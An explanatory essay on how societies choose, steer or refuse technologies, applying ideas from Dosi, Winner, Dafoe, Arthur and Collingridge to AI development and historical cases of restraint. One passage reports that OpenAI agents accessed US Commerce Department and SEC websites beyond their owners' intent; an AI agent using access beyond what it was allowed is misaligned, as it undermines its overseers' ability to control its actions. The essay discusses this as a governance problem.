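# Choosing which AI systems to develop, and whether society can keep control of them

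## What does it mean for a society to choose a technology?

A society chooses a technology when its members, or people acting for them, decide which systems engineers build, how soon they build them and how people may use them. Parliaments do this through laws and budgets, and public agencies do it when they buy equipment. Much of the choice is made less officially, when companies back one design over another, customers buy it, and after some years nobody makes or repairs the alternative. A few companies now build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and those systems change within months, so it matters whether a society chooses through government or leaves the choice to companies and their customers.

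### Technology trajectories

Boing Boing's *How the refrigerator got its hum* (2012), drawing on an essay by the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, recounts how humming electric refrigerators competed in the twentieth century with silent ones that ran on natural gas and also worked. Cowan's larger point, according to Improbable Research's *To fail by looking at all 'failed' technology as failure* (2012), is that the world is full of "failed machines" that did their job well enough but that people no longer use. Once manufacturers and repairers had settled on electricity, inventors had good reason to improve the electric compressor but little reason to improve the gas burner.

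Such a path is a technology trajectory, in which each step makes some later steps easier and others less likely. The idea goes back to the economist Giovanni Dosi's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). Dosi defines a "paradigm" as the outlook that engineers in a field share about which problems matter, which principles solve them and what counts as an improvement. The trajectory is the series of improvements they then make. *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* (Dosi and Nelson, 2009) gives the example of electronics. Engineers who worked with glass valves worried about heat loss and the quality of the vacuum. When solid-state components arrived, heat loss mattered less and miniaturisation mattered much more, and the field changed direction.

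Cimoli and Dosi (1995) argue in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development* that engineers stay on a path because learning is local and cumulative. People look for new techniques close to the ones they already use, and each solution creates the next problem. A faster machine tool, for example, needs different cutting materials, which then require changes elsewhere in the machine. Even large price changes leave the search within fairly narrow limits. A lasting price shock can, however, change which paradigm engineers choose, where a rival exists. If that is right, a tax or subsidy will have more effect on which path engineers choose than on the direction of one they are already on. It may also have to come early because of lock-in, in which an early lead makes one option win even if another would have served better. Dosi did not think anyone could plan this precisely. Economic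 and institutional forces select the paradigm, but, as the STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* notes, Dosi had no mathematical model to predict or engineer the result.

AI has a trajectory of its own. Since about 2020 the industry has concentrated on very large language models, which learn by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text. The Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, traces this to "scaling laws", formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size and its training data. Researchers at Google DeepMind fitted one of the best known in 2022:

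L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here L is the prediction error, N the number of adjustable values in the model, D the amount of training text, and E, A and B are constants. To halve the part of the error that depends on the model's size, a developer must make the model nearly eight times larger. Halving the part that depends on data takes about twelve times as much text. These are large increases, but companies could calculate them in advance, which made it reasonable to spend billions on data centres. Kasy argues that this relationship between scale and error also made it impossible for universities and other non-commercial groups to compete, so it helped determine who would own the technology.

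By the end of 2026 this path has led to AI agents, models that pursue a goal through many steps on a computer with little supervision. The non-profit evaluator METR gives models tasks that people have also done, and rates each task by how long the people took. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports fast gains in work relevant to AI research and growing difficulty in measuring them. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the strongest models finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. Models do less well at work that needs judgement. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR's staff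 found none of the tests that models designed for them useful, and models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

### Four things to choose

A society can choose whether anyone builds a particular kind of AI system, how fast the work goes, what people may use the system for, and who owns it. A society can decide one of these without deciding the others, and which one matters most depends on the kind of AI.

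Most of the argument about narrow tools, which are programs that do a single job, is about how they are used. Kasy describes a health insurer that learns to predict a disease from public facts about people. The insurer can use the predictions to refuse cover, but a hospital could use them to find patients early. Plenty of people would want to forbid the insurer's use, though hardly anyone would want to forbid the statistics behind it.

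General-purpose agents are harder to govern by restricting their uses. An agent that can repair a company's software can also look for a way into somebody else's, and the developer cannot list every use before release. Rules instead have to cover what the agent can access, who may run it, and what its developer must test first. Ownership also matters more, because one company's decision about how its agent behaves by default affects thousands of workplaces.

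Speed is the most pressing question for systems that automate AI research by designing and training their own successors. Newsroom America reports that a METR study in November 2026 suggested AI might already be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. If the whole field doubled its pace, AI would advance as much during the two years it took to pass a law as it used to in four. A society that has accepted such systems in principle may still want to choose how quickly developers hand AI research over to them.

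Mass biometric surveillance, which identifies people in public places by their faces or other bodily features, comes closest to a yes-or-no question. Someone who objects to tracking a whole population will still object if the government does it slowly or a different company owns the cameras. But even here, "not building it" has to be defined, because face-matching software is also used to unlock phones. A society would be refusing the assembled system, with its cameras, its database of identities and its permission to search everyone who walks past.

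### Two senses of "social choice"

In ordinary speech, a social choice is a decision that a whole society makes, or that someone makes on its behalf. Economists also use the term in social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining many people's preferences or interests into one decision. This field includes the theory of voting.

Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, applies the theory to automated decisions. The first step is to say who counts: citizens, residents, everyone alive, future generations, animals? The second is to put a number on how well each person is doing, which might reflect their legal rights, their resources, or how far they get what they themselves prefer. The third is to combine the numbers. For a small change in policy or technology, the change in social welfare is

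dF = Σ ωᵢ · dVᵢ

where dVᵢ is the gain or loss to person i and ωᵢ is the weight that society gives that person's welfare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a scheduling program earns an employer an extra €1,000 a month and costs ten workers €60 each. With equal weights, society is €400 better off. If a euro to a worker counts twice as much as a euro to the employer, the total comes to minus €200. Nothing about the program has changed, and no amount of engineering will say which weights are right.

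Kasy also runs the calculation backwards, starting from the policies a society has adopted and working out the weights that would justify them. Those weights measure whose interests had power. This connects the formula to social choice in the ordinary sense, and to the people who now make the decisions.

### Who decides now

Company leaders make most of the direct decisions. Industry produced more than 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford figures cited in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026). The heads of these companies decide what to train, when to release it and what it will refuse to do. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the benefits. Austin (2026) replies in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. In *Democratic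 AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) call an actor in this position a "unilateral authority", meaning one that needs no one's approval within its own domain. Some companies have given the public a small role. Anthropic had a roughly representative group of Americans propose and rate principles for a model, and trained a research model on the results. It also used one of the clauses, which it chose itself, in training a model it deployed.

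Investors decide whether to fund the next, larger model. By the count Kasy uses, OpenAI had raised $57.9 billion by February 2026, and it spent much of that on computing power. Investors rarely choose what a model does, but a company that needs this much capital has to offer them a plausible return, which limits how slow or cautious it can be. Chip suppliers decide who gets scarce processors, how many and how soon, within any export rules their governments set.

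Governments can influence AI through law, funding and purchasing. A ministry can fund a computing centre, for example, or write conditions into a software contract. Cominassi and Bani, in *Who Decides What Public Money Builds*, treat who pays for AI, who controls it and who decides its purpose as separate political choices, so funding alone does not settle the other two. A government can also choose not to intervene in the pace of development. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, reports that after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other industry leaders called for slower development in September 2026, President Trump rejected the idea, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins".

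Users can choose only among the products on offer. Daly describes choosing which news stories to read without knowing why those stories had appeared on the screen. Users also cannot do much by withholding their data. An insurer's model that learns a pattern across many patients will work about as well without any one person's record. People have more leverage in groups, and Kasy lists strikes, boycotts, press attention, lawsuits, taxes and legislation as ways to use it.

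Kasy argues that power over AI is so lopsided because, in practice, whoever controls the "means of prediction" (data, computing power, expertise and energy) chooses the measurable objective that an AI system maximises. A social media feed maximises the time people spend on it, and a hiring program may screen out applicants who seem likely to join a union. People disagree about what such systems should maximise, and nearly every choice produces winners and losers. Kasy therefore sees the main conflicts over AI as conflicts between people, and thinks it a mistake to present them as a struggle between humans and machines. Kasy proposes giving the people a system affects a say over its objective, for instance through panels chosen by lot.

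This fits the feed and the hiring program well, since both do what their owners want, but it fits the agents of 2026 less well. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It is hard to see whose objective that served. Kasy could answer that executives chose to run such agents with the safeguards they had, and that this was a human decision like any other. That seems true, and it keeps the responsibility with people. But it gives up part of the original claim, because OpenAI controlled the means of prediction and still did not control the result.

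### Capacity for control

A society's capacity for control is its ability to know what a technology is doing, decide about it, and change or stop it in time. A society can have one of these abilities without the others, so having the right to decide about a technology is not enough to control it.

The incident with OpenAI's agents shows a failure of knowing. The agents reached the government websites in the middle of the year, and the company confirmed this in late September. Until then, nobody outside the company could have weighed the incident in deciding what agents should be allowed to do. Knowing also depends on measurement, so METR's difficulty in testing the newest models matters even to people who will never read a technical report.

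To decide, a society needs a body with the authority to act on what it learns. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. It recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. Görgen points out that it names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions, so an alarming audit would go to the board of the company it concerned. When Trump refused to slow development, by contrast, a government did decide. People who dislike that decision object to how the government used its authority, and giving it more authority would not address their objection.

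People may be unable to change or stop a technology even when everyone knows what is wrong with it. Their ability to do so also tends to shrink with time. The British scholar David Collingridge described this as the dilemma of control, in which a technology is easy to change before anyone knows its effects and hard to change afterwards. A user may dislike the surveillance on a social network, for example, and still stay, because anyone who leaves alone mostly loses touch with friends, and friends cannot all agree to move at once. Telephone companies connect calls to each other's customers, so people can change provider without losing touch with anyone. Kasy argues that social networks could technically do the same but deliberately prevent it. A legislature could require the networks to connect with each other.

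## Can a society steer or refuse a technology at all?

A law like that depends on people still being able to decide what becomes of a technology. Technological determinism is the view that they mostly cannot, because technology follows its own course and societies adapt to it. Scholars now use the term mainly as a criticism, and few apply it to themselves. But it covers several arguments, some much stronger than others.

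### The case that it cannot

In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner argued that the technology of production advances in roughly one order, with the steam mill after the hand mill and nuclear power after electricity. Inventors in different places often make the same discovery around the same time, and most advances are small steps from what came before. Heilbroner attributed the order to limits on what people know and can make. For example, James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to fit a steam engine's piston to its cylinder, and nobody could produce such engines in quantity until a machine-tool industry existed.

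Heilbroner was more careful about the effects on society, and recommended a "soft determinism". A steam mill needs workers who come to the factory when the machinery is running, whoever owns it. But the Soviet Union and the United States ran similar machines under very different political systems. Even if Heilbroner is right that technologies have to appear in a certain order, a society can still refuse the next one. Nuclear power has to come after electricity, but a country with electricity can turn nuclear power down, as Austria did in 1978.

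*Autonomous Technology*, by the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977), examines the many claims that technology has escaped human control. Winner thought the idea "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, and asked why so many sensible people believed it. Part of the answer is that societies drift. People adopt a new device without knowing what it will do, and they do not insist on finding out because they expect some of the surprises to be good. They then accept the bad surprises as necessary for progress. Winner called this "voluntary determinism". It is a problem for democratic politics because people are supposed to organise to defend their interests, and they cannot organise against a harm they have not yet noticed.

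Winner also described a "technological imperative", in which each addition to a technological system seems necessary when it is proposed, though nobody chose the system as a whole. A car is useless without roads, fuel and repair shops, so a society that adopts cars has to supply those too. Once households run on electricity, anyone who opposes the next power station seems to oppose light and heat.

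Seymour Melman, a critic of the American arms industry whom Winner quotes, objected that people may be captives, "but only of other men". This is close to Kasy's view that conflicts over AI are conflicts between people. Winner took the objection seriously, and offered to agree with any reader who sent in a list of changes that people had freely chosen. He also recognised that the idea of runaway technology makes a convenient excuse. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, used it as a partial defence of the Nazi regime's actions, a defence Winner did not accept.

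Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technological determinism has consequences when influential people believe it, whether or not it is true. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars have long recognised determinism's antidemocratic slant. If lawmakers think nobody can stop a technology, they will not try, and they will then appear to have been right.

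Drift and the imperative explain why societies so rarely choose, but they do not show that a society would fail if it asked its questions in advance and turned down the next power station. The political scientist Allan Dafoe makes an argument that is harder to answer, because it applies even to people who ask all the right questions. He published it in 2015 and discussed it again in a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, when he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

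The historian Lynn White wrote that a new device merely opens a door and compels nobody to go through it. Dafoe replies that military and economic competition compels people to go through. Suppose ten countries could adopt a new weapon, or a new way of running factories, and nine would rather not. If the tenth adopts it and gains an advantage, it can take territory or customers from the rest until they copy it or lose the means to live as they prefer. After enough rounds, the technologies in use are the ones that help in competition, whatever most people wanted. Governments can foresee this without first losing a war. Dafoe compares them to aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing a plane.

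Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, brought gunmaking under central control and paid gunsmiths not to make guns. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. Within fifteen years the regime had fallen, and its successors set out to learn all they could from Western industry. The historian David Howell has shown that peasants kept many guns to protect their crops from animals, so Dafoe goes too far in saying that Japan lost the technology. But the shoguns did hold back military technology for more than two centuries, until a foreign fleet ended the policy. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, points out that the sea had protected Japan until then.

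The argument is only as strong as the advantage a technology gives. Wiblin asks whether Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, really designs its cities with invasion in mind. Dafoe agrees that military competition has weakened a good deal, though warnings about national security still influence governments. Even weapons do not always fit the theory. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. South Korea gave up its programme in the 1970s under pressure from the United States, which also protected it. It still had a dangerous neighbour, but the alliance made it safer to go without the bomb and riskier to build one.

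### Social shaping and momentum

People who study inventions closely tend to find choices everywhere. The New Atlantis' *Remembering Thomas P. Hughes* describes how the historian Thomas Hughes and the sociologists Wiebe Bijker and Trevor Pinch came to see technology as "socially constructed", meaning that politics, economics and culture shape an invention and the invention shapes them in return. Pinch and Bijker's best-known case is the bicycle. In the 1870s young men liked the high-wheeler because it was fast and a little dangerous, and many other people disliked it for the same reasons. Makers tried dozens of designs before the low "safety bicycle" won. It won partly because air-filled tyres, meant to reduce vibration, also turned out to be good for racing.

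Geography also shapes technology. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, praises a study of steamboats by the economic historian Louis Hunter, who found that boats on the Mississippi differed in technical details from boats on eastern waters because the rivers differed. Hughes thought Hunter's work made it hard to believe that one way of doing things is best everywhere.

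Dafoe accepts most of these findings but thinks they depend on how closely one looks. Scientists who studied waves only by watching the wind and throwing stones into water might doubt that the Moon raises the sea, since none of them would have seen it happen, but the tide would still come in. War is similarly easy to miss, because it is rare in any one engineer's life but common over several centuries. This seems a fair reply, but it leaves plenty of room for choice. Riders and makers could settle on one bicycle or another without leaving their country open to attack, and a great many technologies are more like bicycles than cannon in this respect.

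Hughes took a position between the two camps. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), his history of electric power attributes the grid's growth to both social pressures and what the science allowed. But Hughes also thought that big systems acquire "momentum", which The Society Pages describes as a matter of both money and habit. Companies invest in factories and people build careers around a system, so more and more of them have something to lose from a change. On this view, society does more to shape a system while it is young, and the system does more to shape society as it matures, a condition Collingridge called entrenchment. For example, an American city that spread out to suit drivers cannot easily become one where people walk.

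Momentum does not always preserve the systems people are used to. Britain long had many small local power companies, which Hughes thought suited the country's tradition of local government but which were expensive to run. The First World War made the cost hard to ignore, and in 1926 Parliament set up a national grid. Dafoe takes this as another case of competition overriding a preference, though here the change took decades and an act of Parliament.

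### Arthur's model of lock-in

Choice can also narrow when nobody is competing and nobody makes a mistake. The economist W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) starts with an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road, with no preference for one or the other. Once enough drivers happen to choose the same side, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, everyone has a good reason to join them.

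In Arthur's model people arrive one at a time, and each picks option A or option B for good. R-users prefer A and S-users prefer B, and the next person to arrive is equally likely to be either. Both options improve as more people adopt them. If n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of people who have already chosen each, suppose that the benefits are as follows:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| R-user | 10 + n(A) | 8 + n(B) |
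| S-user | 8 + n(A) | 10 + n(B) |

At the start everyone follows their own taste. But an S-user does better with A once 8 + n(A) exceeds 10 + n(B), or once A leads by more than 2. R-users want A anyway, so from then on everyone picks A and its lead can only grow. If B gets more than 2 ahead, everyone picks B.

Until then the lead goes up or down by one depending on who happens to arrive next. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats this as a "gambler's ruin" problem, in which a player who keeps betting on coin tosses eventually reaches one of two limits. If people who are indifferent follow their own taste, A has a 1/2 chance of winning at the start, 2/3 once it leads by one and 5/6 once it leads by two. On average it takes only nine people to fix the choice for everyone after them.

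The cost of steering rises just as fast. If the first three people all happen to be R-users, the next S-user would get 11 from A and 10 from B, so a government could keep B in use with a payment of slightly more than 1. After a hundred people have chosen A, an S-user would get 108 from A and still only 10 from B, so the payment would have to exceed 98.

The winning technology can also be the worse one. If B improved by 2 with each adopter instead of 1, the next S-user after the same three R-users would still get 11 from A and 10 from B, and would still pick A. After a hundred people had adopted A, an R-user would get 110 from it, but could have had 208 from B if those hundred people had chosen B instead. Nearly everyone would end up worse off, even though each person had chosen sensibly. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds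 that people who try to guess what later adopters will do can make lock-in worse.

In the model, nobody can wait, change their mind or own a technology, so no company can sell at a loss to get ahead. The model also leaves out governments, which can act on behalf of everyone. A society can get out of lock-in if somebody has the authority to move everyone at once. Sweden, for example, moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on one morning in 1967. About 83 per cent of voters had wanted to stay on the left in a 1955 referendum, but parliament later overruled them.

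It is also unclear how often markets lock in the worse option. The usual examples are the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS video recorder, but the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the evidence against QWERTY was poor. Dafoe suspects that people overstate many such claims, and that the winning technology was often more practical. In AI, Maas suggests that an early commitment to symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules, may have delayed neural networks by decades. Dafoe thinks neural networks needed cheap computing power anyway. If so, more funding in 1970 would not have brought them about much sooner.

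### Governments and voters that said no

The United States gave up its supersonic airliner in 1971. The federal government was paying for most of the development of Boeing's design, so Congress could stop it by withholding the money. Both houses narrowly voted to do so in March. Opponents had complained about the expense and the sonic booms, which the government had tested on the people of Oklahoma City for six months in 1964. Supporters said the country would lose its lead in aviation to Britain and France, which were building Concorde.

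This is Dafoe's argument almost word for word, and it turned out to be wrong. Concorde flew passengers from 1976 to 2003 but never came close to repaying what the two governments had spent on it. The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner carried passengers for less than a year. The American refusal held because the rivals who went ahead gained very little. Congress had refused only funding, and a separate 1973 federal rule banned civil supersonic flight over land. Private companies were developing supersonic aircraft again by June 2025, when President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to repeal that rule.

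Austria built a nuclear plant and then refused to run it. The plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, was ready to start when the government put it to a referendum in November 1978, and 50.5 per cent voted against. Some of them were probably voting against Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who had hinted at resigning if the plant lost. Parliament banned nuclear power the next month. The owners kept the plant in working order until 1985, hoping voters would change their minds, but the Chernobyl accident the following year ended any chance of that. In 1999 Austria wrote the ban into its constitution.

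Austria's decision to leave the reactor unused goes against a simple reading of momentum, since the money had been spent and the reactor was built. But no Austrian home or factory depended on it yet. The country had plenty of hydropower, could import electricity and later built a coal-fired station nearby. Winner's imperative still applied in a way, because Austrians had to get their power from somewhere, and some of it came from coal.

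Britain cut AI research for a different reason, which was that the results had disappointed. In 1972 the Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's academic research, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. His 1973 report found that work on general-purpose robots had been disappointing, and that programs that could solve toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. The council withdrew most of its support, and AI research survived at only a few universities for about ten years. In 1983 the British government responded to Japan's large programme to build "fifth-generation" computers with its own research programme, Alvey, which included AI.

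Lighthill complained that AI did not work, so funders gave up nothing they thought valuable by cutting it, and they changed their minds when a rival seemed to think it did work. American laboratories had carried on in the meantime, despite cuts of their own. Maas records a similar episode in the United States, where the defence research agency DARPA dropped a ten-year effort to build "machines that think" in the early 1990s and moved the money to more practical computing. A public funder can slow a field down if it pays for most of the work, but it cannot slow companies that raise their money elsewhere.

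### Scientists who refused

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried that the experiments might produce bacteria that carried cancer-causing genes or resisted antibiotics. Biologists complied. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume all but the most dangerous experiments, under safety rules that were stricter for riskier work. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this agreement in 1976, and relaxed them over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

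The pause lasted about seven months. It was easy to keep because few laboratories could do the experiments, their members knew each other, and everybody expected to start again soon. The scientists also chose what to discuss, which was laboratory accidents and mostly not weapons, while the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret programme that went on to engineer more dangerous germs. People outside the field had a say only afterwards. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents looked into them. The council then allowed the experiments under extra conditions.

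Biologists also tried to restrain human germline editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the child can pass on. In December 2015 an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to try this in a pregnancy until it was safe and had broad public support. Three years later the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from edited embryos. China had guidelines against the practice, but no specific criminal penalty. Several American scientists had known about He's plans and had not spoken out publicly.

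A Chinese court sent He to prison for three years in December 2019, and state media confirmed that a second couple in the experiment had had an edited baby. A new criminal law covered the implanting of edited embryos from 2021. Scientists elsewhere called for a moratorium. By 2025 no births beyond these three had come to light, so the stronger rules may be working, although secret editing is hard to rule out. The tools are cheap enough that one person with a willing clinic can break the agreement. In 2025 American start-ups began raising money to study embryo editing, which had until then offered investors very little.

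The refusal of mirror bacteria came at the earliest stage, before anyone had made one. The molecules of life come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite set from every known organism. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not notice such a bacterium, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that nobody should make one unless new evidence showed it was safe. Some of them, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards mirror cells and stopped.

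The refusal to make mirror cells has held so far, but it has hardly been tested, because the scientists thought such a cell was at least ten years away and nobody earns a living from one. The scientists were also careful not to object to making single mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs, so chemists lost little by agreeing.

Computer scientists had far less success against the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1983 plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In June 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the project. He argued that nobody could trust the shield's software, because nobody could test it under real conditions before it had to stop an actual attack. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility took up the argument, and thousands of academics, many of them physicists, pledged to refuse money from the project.

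They could refuse only their own labour, and the government found others to do the work. It spent tens of billions of dollars on the programme before renaming it in 1993, but never built the shield that Reagan had described. Maas attributes the abandonment of two of its weapons, Excalibur and Brilliant Pebbles, to worries about risk and treaty commitments. Those worries may have contributed, but the end of the Cold War, the cost and poor test results probably mattered at least as much. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new missile shield with interceptors in space. Parnas's criticism of the software may well have been right, but it did not stop a project that a government wanted for its security.

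### How typical are these cases?

Someone could pick seven cases to support almost any conclusion, so a longer list helps. In a comment on the project, Maas said there were about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much more work. The candidates include nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons that spread radioactive dust, and a Soviet forerunner of the internet.

Maas thinks that people underestimate how common restraint is. They remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, while weapons that nobody built get little attention. People also tend to assume afterwards that those weapons would never have worked. This bias is probably real, and it would make historians too pessimistic about restraint.

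But looking for cases of restraint introduces a bias in the other direction. A fair estimate of how often restraint works would have to include failed attempts, which a list of abandoned technologies leaves out. In 1899, for example, several powers agreed at The Hague not to use shells that spread poison gas, but from 1915 armies used gas on a huge scale. The list also includes cases that don't fit Maas's own definition of restraint as a decision to withhold a technology. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for thousands of years because nobody had thought of it, and English investors avoided mechanical sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. In other cases, the cause is open to dispute. Maas writes that early electric cars declined because buyers found petrol cars more masculine and better for touring, but weak batteries explain much of the decline without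 a cultural cause.

So the list cannot give a success rate, but a few solid cases are enough to refute the claim that nobody ever turns down a technology that looks useful. The nuclear programmes are the best of these cases, because the states that held back had something real to lose.

### How far AI resembles them

Maas lists features that seem to have helped when one country or institution held back on its own: development was long and uncertain, with nothing to sell along the way; a single institution was in charge; or the public disliked the idea. In 2022 Maas judged all of these to be weak or missing in AI. The first has weakened since then, because companies now sell each generation of models while they train the next. Public dislike has grown, at least in the United States, where most people now tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast.

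AI researchers who refuse to work on a system are in much the same position as Parnas, since an employer with enough money can usually replace them. Congress could end the supersonic airliner by cutting off one source of funding, but AI developers draw on investors in many countries. But training the most capable models takes enormous data centres and scarce chips. In this respect AI is easier to restrain than embryo editing, which one determined researcher can do quietly in a clinic. On Dafoe's argument, though, the most important question is whether rival companies and states would all hold back.

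The scope of a refusal also matters. Austria rejected nuclear power but still used electricity from other sources. The biologists who opposed making mirror cells in 2024 did not object to work on mirror molecules. A ban on one kind of AI system would have many such precedents, but a refusal of AI as a whole would have few. Britain tried to do without most of its AI research, and that attempt lasted only a decade.

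Maas suggests that lawyers and officials could also work on the conditions around AI, for example by redirecting investment in hardware so that a safer line of research gets the early lead. This is like the small payment Arthur describes, made when A is only just ahead. There was perhaps still time for it in 2022. Since then the industry has spent vast sums on data centres for large language models, and each new one has made changing direction more expensive.

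## Why is a technology hardest to change once its effects are known?

The rising cost of changing a technology would matter less if people could tell at the start which direction was right. David Collingridge, who described the dilemma of control, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that they usually cannot. Early on, people can change a technology but know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

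Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers could have changed almost anything about it, but nobody could have foreseen what it would do to city air. The chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles smog to car exhaust only in the 1950s. By then Americans owned tens of millions of cars and had built their suburbs around them.

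Collingridge thought better forecasting was a hopeless solution for a new technology. A gambler at a roulette wheel knows every possible result and its odds, but the car makers of 1908 could not even have listed the possible effects of their cars. Collingridge called this ignorance. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people can never prove a theory right, and that they learn by finding their mistakes. He therefore worked mostly on why technologies become hard to change and how to prevent it.

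### How a technology becomes entrenched

A technology becomes entrenched mainly because other things come to depend on it. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and car makers then designed engines that relied on it. To remove the lead, governments needed car makers to change their engines, refiners to change their petrol and filling stations to install separate pumps, and none of these businesses had much reason to go first. Entrenchment differs from lock-in, which describes how one option beats its rivals, because a technology can become entrenched without ever having a rival.

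Some technologies become much harder to change than others by the time their effects are known. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the warning signs that Collingridge used: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, big irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. If a power station takes ten years to build and a country orders one every year, it will have ordered ten before the first produces any electricity. Large units mean that one bad design affects a large share of the supply. Owners who have borrowed heavily need to keep the plant running to repay the loan, and they can seldom use its specialised equipment for anything else.

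Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners feared shortages more than surpluses, so they forecast generous growth in demand and built enough power stations to meet it. Consumers then found uses for the extra electricity, which made the forecast look right. Similarly, a company that fears running short of computing power for AI may build too many data centres, and then add AI to products whose users did not ask for it.

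Competition also makes a technology harder to change, because rivals put their effort into improving the same design and stop looking at alternatives. So does dogmatism among experts, who often owe their careers to the technology they are judging. Genus and Stirling give the example of Robert Kehoe, the leading American authority on lead in the 1930s. The lead industry paid for much of his research, and his findings led to a limit for safe exposure that turned out to be wrong.

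AI has a version of this problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so independent scientists cannot afford to repeat the work. Companies also keep some models for internal use that are more capable than the ones they sell. As a result, most of the people who know a new model well work for its developer.

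### Corrigible decisions

Collingridge's remedy was to make decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. If such a decision is a mistake, people find out quickly and cheaply, it does little damage in the meantime, and they can fix it without much delay or expense.

This reasoning favours building many small units rather than a few large ones, and using more than one design, so that no single failure is a disaster. If nobody knows what a correction would cost, it favours the option with the lowest fixed costs, because that money is lost if the choice was wrong. It also favours monitoring a technology after it is in general use. Collingridge adopted the political scientist Charles Lindblom's idea that governments should proceed in small steps, and he wanted groups with different interests to share the decisions, each with a veto. He thought it best to avoid decisions that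 could not be taken in small steps.

He admitted that flexibility is expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country needs 1,000 megawatts of generating capacity. It could build one large station for €2 billion, which would take ten years. Or it could build twenty small ones at €120 million each, in groups of four, with each group taking two years. The small stations cost €2.4 billion altogether, so the country pays an extra €400 million for flexibility. But if the design is bad, it finds out after two years and has lost €480 million, whereas with the large station it finds out after ten years and has lost €2 billion. If p is the chance that the design is bad, the small stations are cheaper on average when

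1,520p > 400(1 − p)

with the amounts in millions of euros. This is true when p is more than about 21 per cent.

### The price of flexibility

Croy's main objection is that nobody knows these figures when they have to choose. In 1908, people could no more estimate the cost of monitoring air pollution than foresee the pollution itself. Collingridge wanted people to manage without forecasts, but without any forecast they cannot tell how much flexibility is worth having. Flexibility may matter little if their mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial, and people in a hurry, as researchers looking for an AIDS cure were, may have good reason to accept a more rigid plan. Even keeping options open requires a forecast, because every decision closes some options and opens others, and people have to predict which ones they will want.

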